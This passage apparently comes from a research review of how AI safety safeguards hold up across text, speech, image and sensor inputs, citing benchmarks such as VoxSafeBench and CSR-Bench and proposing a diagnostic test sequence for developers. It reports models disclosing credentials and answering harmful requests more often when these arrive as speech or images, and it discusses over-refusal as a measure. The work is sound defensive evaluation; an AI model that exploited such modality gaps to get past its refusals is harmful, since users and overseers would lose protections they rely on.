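VoxSafeBench also has one clear case of a safeguard that works in text and fails in speech. Models had to avoid restating credentials, such as account numbers and API keys, even when a user asked the model to repeat, format or save them. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the credentials in 23.9% of cases with text and 77.7% with clean speech. Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose from 68.5% to 89.8%, while the rate fell slightly in the open models. It is debatable whether a model should refuse to repeat a user's own account number, but the right answer shouldn't depend on whether the user typed or spoke the request.

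### Hearing a risk without acting on it

The models did much worse when the words were harmless. A response counted as appropriate only if it named the relevant sound, such as the child's voice, and then warned the user or refused. The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Pro.

| Risk | Recognised when asked | Appropriate response to the audio | Appropriate response with the risk written out |
|---|---|---|---|
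| Speaker is a child | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

A system message had told the models that the speaker, the delivery and the background might matter, so they would probably do worse in ordinary use.

These failures aren't lost refusals, since an adult who asks about a power drill should get an answer. To find the cause, let $A$ be a model's score on the audio, $T$ its score with the risk written out, and $R$ the best score that any of three strong text models reached with the same written risk. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

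$$R-A=(T-A)+(R-T)$$

For the child's voice, $R$ is 92.5%. Of the 53.0-point shortfall, 45.5 points disappear when the text states that the speaker is a child, and 7.5 remain. Gemini-3-Pro therefore usually responds well to a child identified in text, but often fails to when the voice is the only cue. For the angry voice, 15.7 points disappear and 56.8 remain, so the model usually responds badly even when the text states that the speaker is angry. Only the angry voice clearly fits the idea of a risk that earlier training failed to cover.

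A large $T-A$ could also mean that the model failed to detect the cue, so Wang, Liu and colleagues asked about it directly. Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker as a child in 90.0% of clips but responded appropriately to only 0.5%. However, every clip contained a child's voice, so a model that tended to answer "child" would score well whatever the audio contained. Kimi-Audio scored 1.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that models can strongly favour one answer. Adding adult voices would show how much of the 90.0% is real recognition.

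Most of the speech was synthetic. Replacing it with human recordings changed average scores by at most 3.2 points, but the recordings didn't cover children's voices or slurred speech.

### Images and text that are harmful only together

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for images. Its safety test pairs a harmless-looking image with a harmless-sounding question, and the combination is dangerous. One example is a picture of household chemicals with a question about mixing them in a sprayer. To create a text version, Gemini combined the image and the question into one sentence.

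Twelve of the 13 models compared gave safe responses less often with the image, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points, and one gave them more often.

| Model | Safe responses, text | Safe responses, image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.6% | 43.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| MiniCPM-4.5 | 40.2% | 44.9% |

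Averaged over the 13 models, the rate was 58.0% with text and 51.2% with images. The models therefore failed on 42% of the text-only requests, and images raised the failure rate by only about 7 points. Most of the failures seem to occur because the models don't recognise these dangers in any form.

Even the 7 points may overstate the effect of the image. The rewritten sentence can state the danger more plainly than the picture does, as the captions could in Zou and colleagues' experiment. The way requests were selected could also have widened the gap. For the part of the test based on existing datasets, Liu, Shi and colleagues kept only pairs where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had given an unsafe or controversial response to the version with the image. They didn't select the text versions this way, so some of those would, by chance, be easier to answer safely.

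Another part of CSR-Bench uses alarming questions that the image makes harmless, such as a question about an assassination beside a screenshot of a video game. All 13 models answered fewer of these with the image than in the text version. If adding an image made models more compliant in general, they would have answered more. Poor use of the image explains both results better, because a model that doesn't connect the picture with the question will miss some dangers and some reasons to answer. The exact figures are doubtful, though, since the paper gives Qwen3-VL-8B's score on this part as 63.1% in one place and 84.1% in another.

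### Models trained on several inputs from the start

Training a model on text, images and audio together could prevent the original problem, because no new encoder would be added to a finished text model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the Gemini 3 series as "natively multimodal", and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes GPT-4o as accepting any combination of text, audio, image and video.

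Jointly trained models still have large safety gaps. Gemini-3-Pro protected credentials much better in text than in speech, and GPT-4o-Audio never responded appropriately to the child's voice. Joint training evidently doesn't ensure that a safeguard works equally well for every kind of input. Safety training comes later and may still use mostly text.

In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' experiment, a blank image hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of unsafe responses. In CSR-Bench, however, its rate of safe responses was 8.3 points lower with images than with text, about the same drop as in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The mere presence of an image doesn't seem to disturb the model's refusal, but the model still misses some dangers that depend on what the image shows.

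These comparisons can't isolate the effect of joint training, because the companies' models also differ from LLaVA in size, data and safety training. A fair test would train the same architecture both ways and then give both versions the same safety data.

### System cards

AI companies publish safety results for new models in system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for text and for combined text and images. The table gives the share of answers from the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that didn't violate OpenAI's policies.

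| Category | Text | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Extremism | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Self-harm | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Sexual or erotic content | 94.8% | 98.6% |

The model's higher scores with images may not mean it is safer with them, because the two columns come from different requests and OpenAI built the text set around cases that earlier models had handled badly. A harmless answer also counts as a success, so the scores aren't refusal rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, generally did better on the image tests than GPT-5.6 Sol.

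OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares new voice models with older ones. On difficult synthetic speech about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 63% for its predecessor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives separate figures for text and images, but only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these results can show whether a model would answer the same request differently if it were given as text, speech or an image.

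### What should matter for a new encoder

The evidence from images and speech doesn't directly cover encoders for sensor readings, time series or a robot's own movements. There is some evidence for video. Harmful videos weakened refusal in most of the models in *V-DEAL*, and MARS restored much of it in Qwen3-VL. A robot may not need a new kind of encoder. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which Google DeepMind built on Gemini 3.5 Flash for reasoning about physical tasks, takes text, images, video and audio. For other inputs, the mechanisms suggest three things to look at.

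A safety-trained model can miss a danger if the encoder and projector compress the input too much. Suppose a gas sensor gives the readings 0, 0, 0 and 80 in one room and 20, 20, 20 and 20 in another. A projector that averages them passes on 20 in both cases. If a peak of 80 is dangerous but a steady 20 is not, the backbone has no basis for warning about only the first room, however good its safety training. Correcting the hidden state afterwards can't recover the lost information.

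Compression also affects the share of the prompt that the new input occupies. Eight sensor vectors added to a twenty-token request would take up 29% of the positions, far less than LLaVA's visual tokens. Fewer vectors might disturb refusal less, but a few very long or unusual ones could still have a strong effect.

The form of the vectors may also matter. Aloufi and colleagues distinguish models that receive audio as continuous vectors from those that convert it into discrete tokens, often by adding new tokens to the vocabulary. Discrete tokens limit the backbone to a fixed set of input vectors. But safety training on text wouldn't have included the new tokens, so they could be as unfamiliar to the backbone as continuous vectors.

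Tuning the backbone is a separate risk because it can weaken the model's refusal of harmful text-only requests, even when the tuning data is harmless. Freezing the backbone preserves this refusal. Tuning on the same questions can also have different effects depending on whether they are audio or text, as it did in Audio Flamingo 3, so developers can't assume that a safe text dataset will remain safe when converted to audio.

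The third factor is whether the input has a text equivalent. Speech has a transcript, so refusal learned from text can apply to it. Developers can also train a projector on the backbone's own responses to text, as DeSTA2.5 does, or steer the model with directions found in text, as SARSteer does. A caption describes only part of an image. A vibration pattern that precedes a machine failure may have no common description. In that case the backbone may never have learned that the pattern is dangerous, and the developer would need new safety data rather than a repair of the old refusal.

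### A test sequence for developers

A developer could separate these causes with six tests, using the same judge and the same system message throughout.

1. Send harmful requests as text and in the new form, with the same content. If there is no exact text version, write out the relevant content, and also ask the model directly whether it can detect that content. Include inputs without it, to catch a model that always gives the same answer.
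2. Send the text requests with an empty input, such as a blank image, silence or a flat sensor signal. Adding neutral text of the same length would control for the length of the prompt.
3. Send the requests as text alone to the backbone from before multimodal training and to the tuned one.
4. In the finished model, find the refusal direction from text requests and measure each state's component $c$ along it, starting from the midpoint between the refused and accepted text averages.
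5. Reset this component to its value for the text version of the request, leave the rest of the state alone, and see whether refusal returns. Repeat with random directions and with directions that separate two groups of harmless requests.
6. Repeat the tests with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and count refusals.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The model fails even when the text states the danger | Its training doesn't cover the risk |
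| It handles the danger in writing and can detect it in the new input, but still responds unsafely | It doesn't apply what it knows to this input |
| It can't detect the danger when asked | The encoder or projector lost the information, or the backbone can't read it |
| An empty input raises the unsafe rate | The presence of the input weakens refusal, through unfamiliar vectors or a learned habit of complying |
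| The tuned backbone refuses less text than the original | Training changed the weights in a way that weakens refusal |
| $c$ falls for harmful and harmless requests alike | The input moves states towards acceptance |
| $c$ falls for harmful requests and rises for harmless ones | The input makes the two harder to tell apart |
| $c$ stays the same but the unsafe rate rises | Something outside this direction affects refusal |
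| The reset restores refusal and the control directions don't | The change in $c$ contributes to the unsafe answers |
| The model refuses many more harmless requests | A low unsafe rate partly reflects excessive caution |

Several of these results can occur together. Telling unfamiliar vectors from a habit of complying still takes a backbone that stayed frozen.

Matched requests make small tests more informative because the developer can count the answers that change. If 12 answers turn from safe to harmful and 3 turn from harmful to safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. But small tests can't rule out rare failures. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 independent requests could still answer nearly 3% of all such requests harmfully, and an attacker who searches for requests that work would get harmful answers more often.
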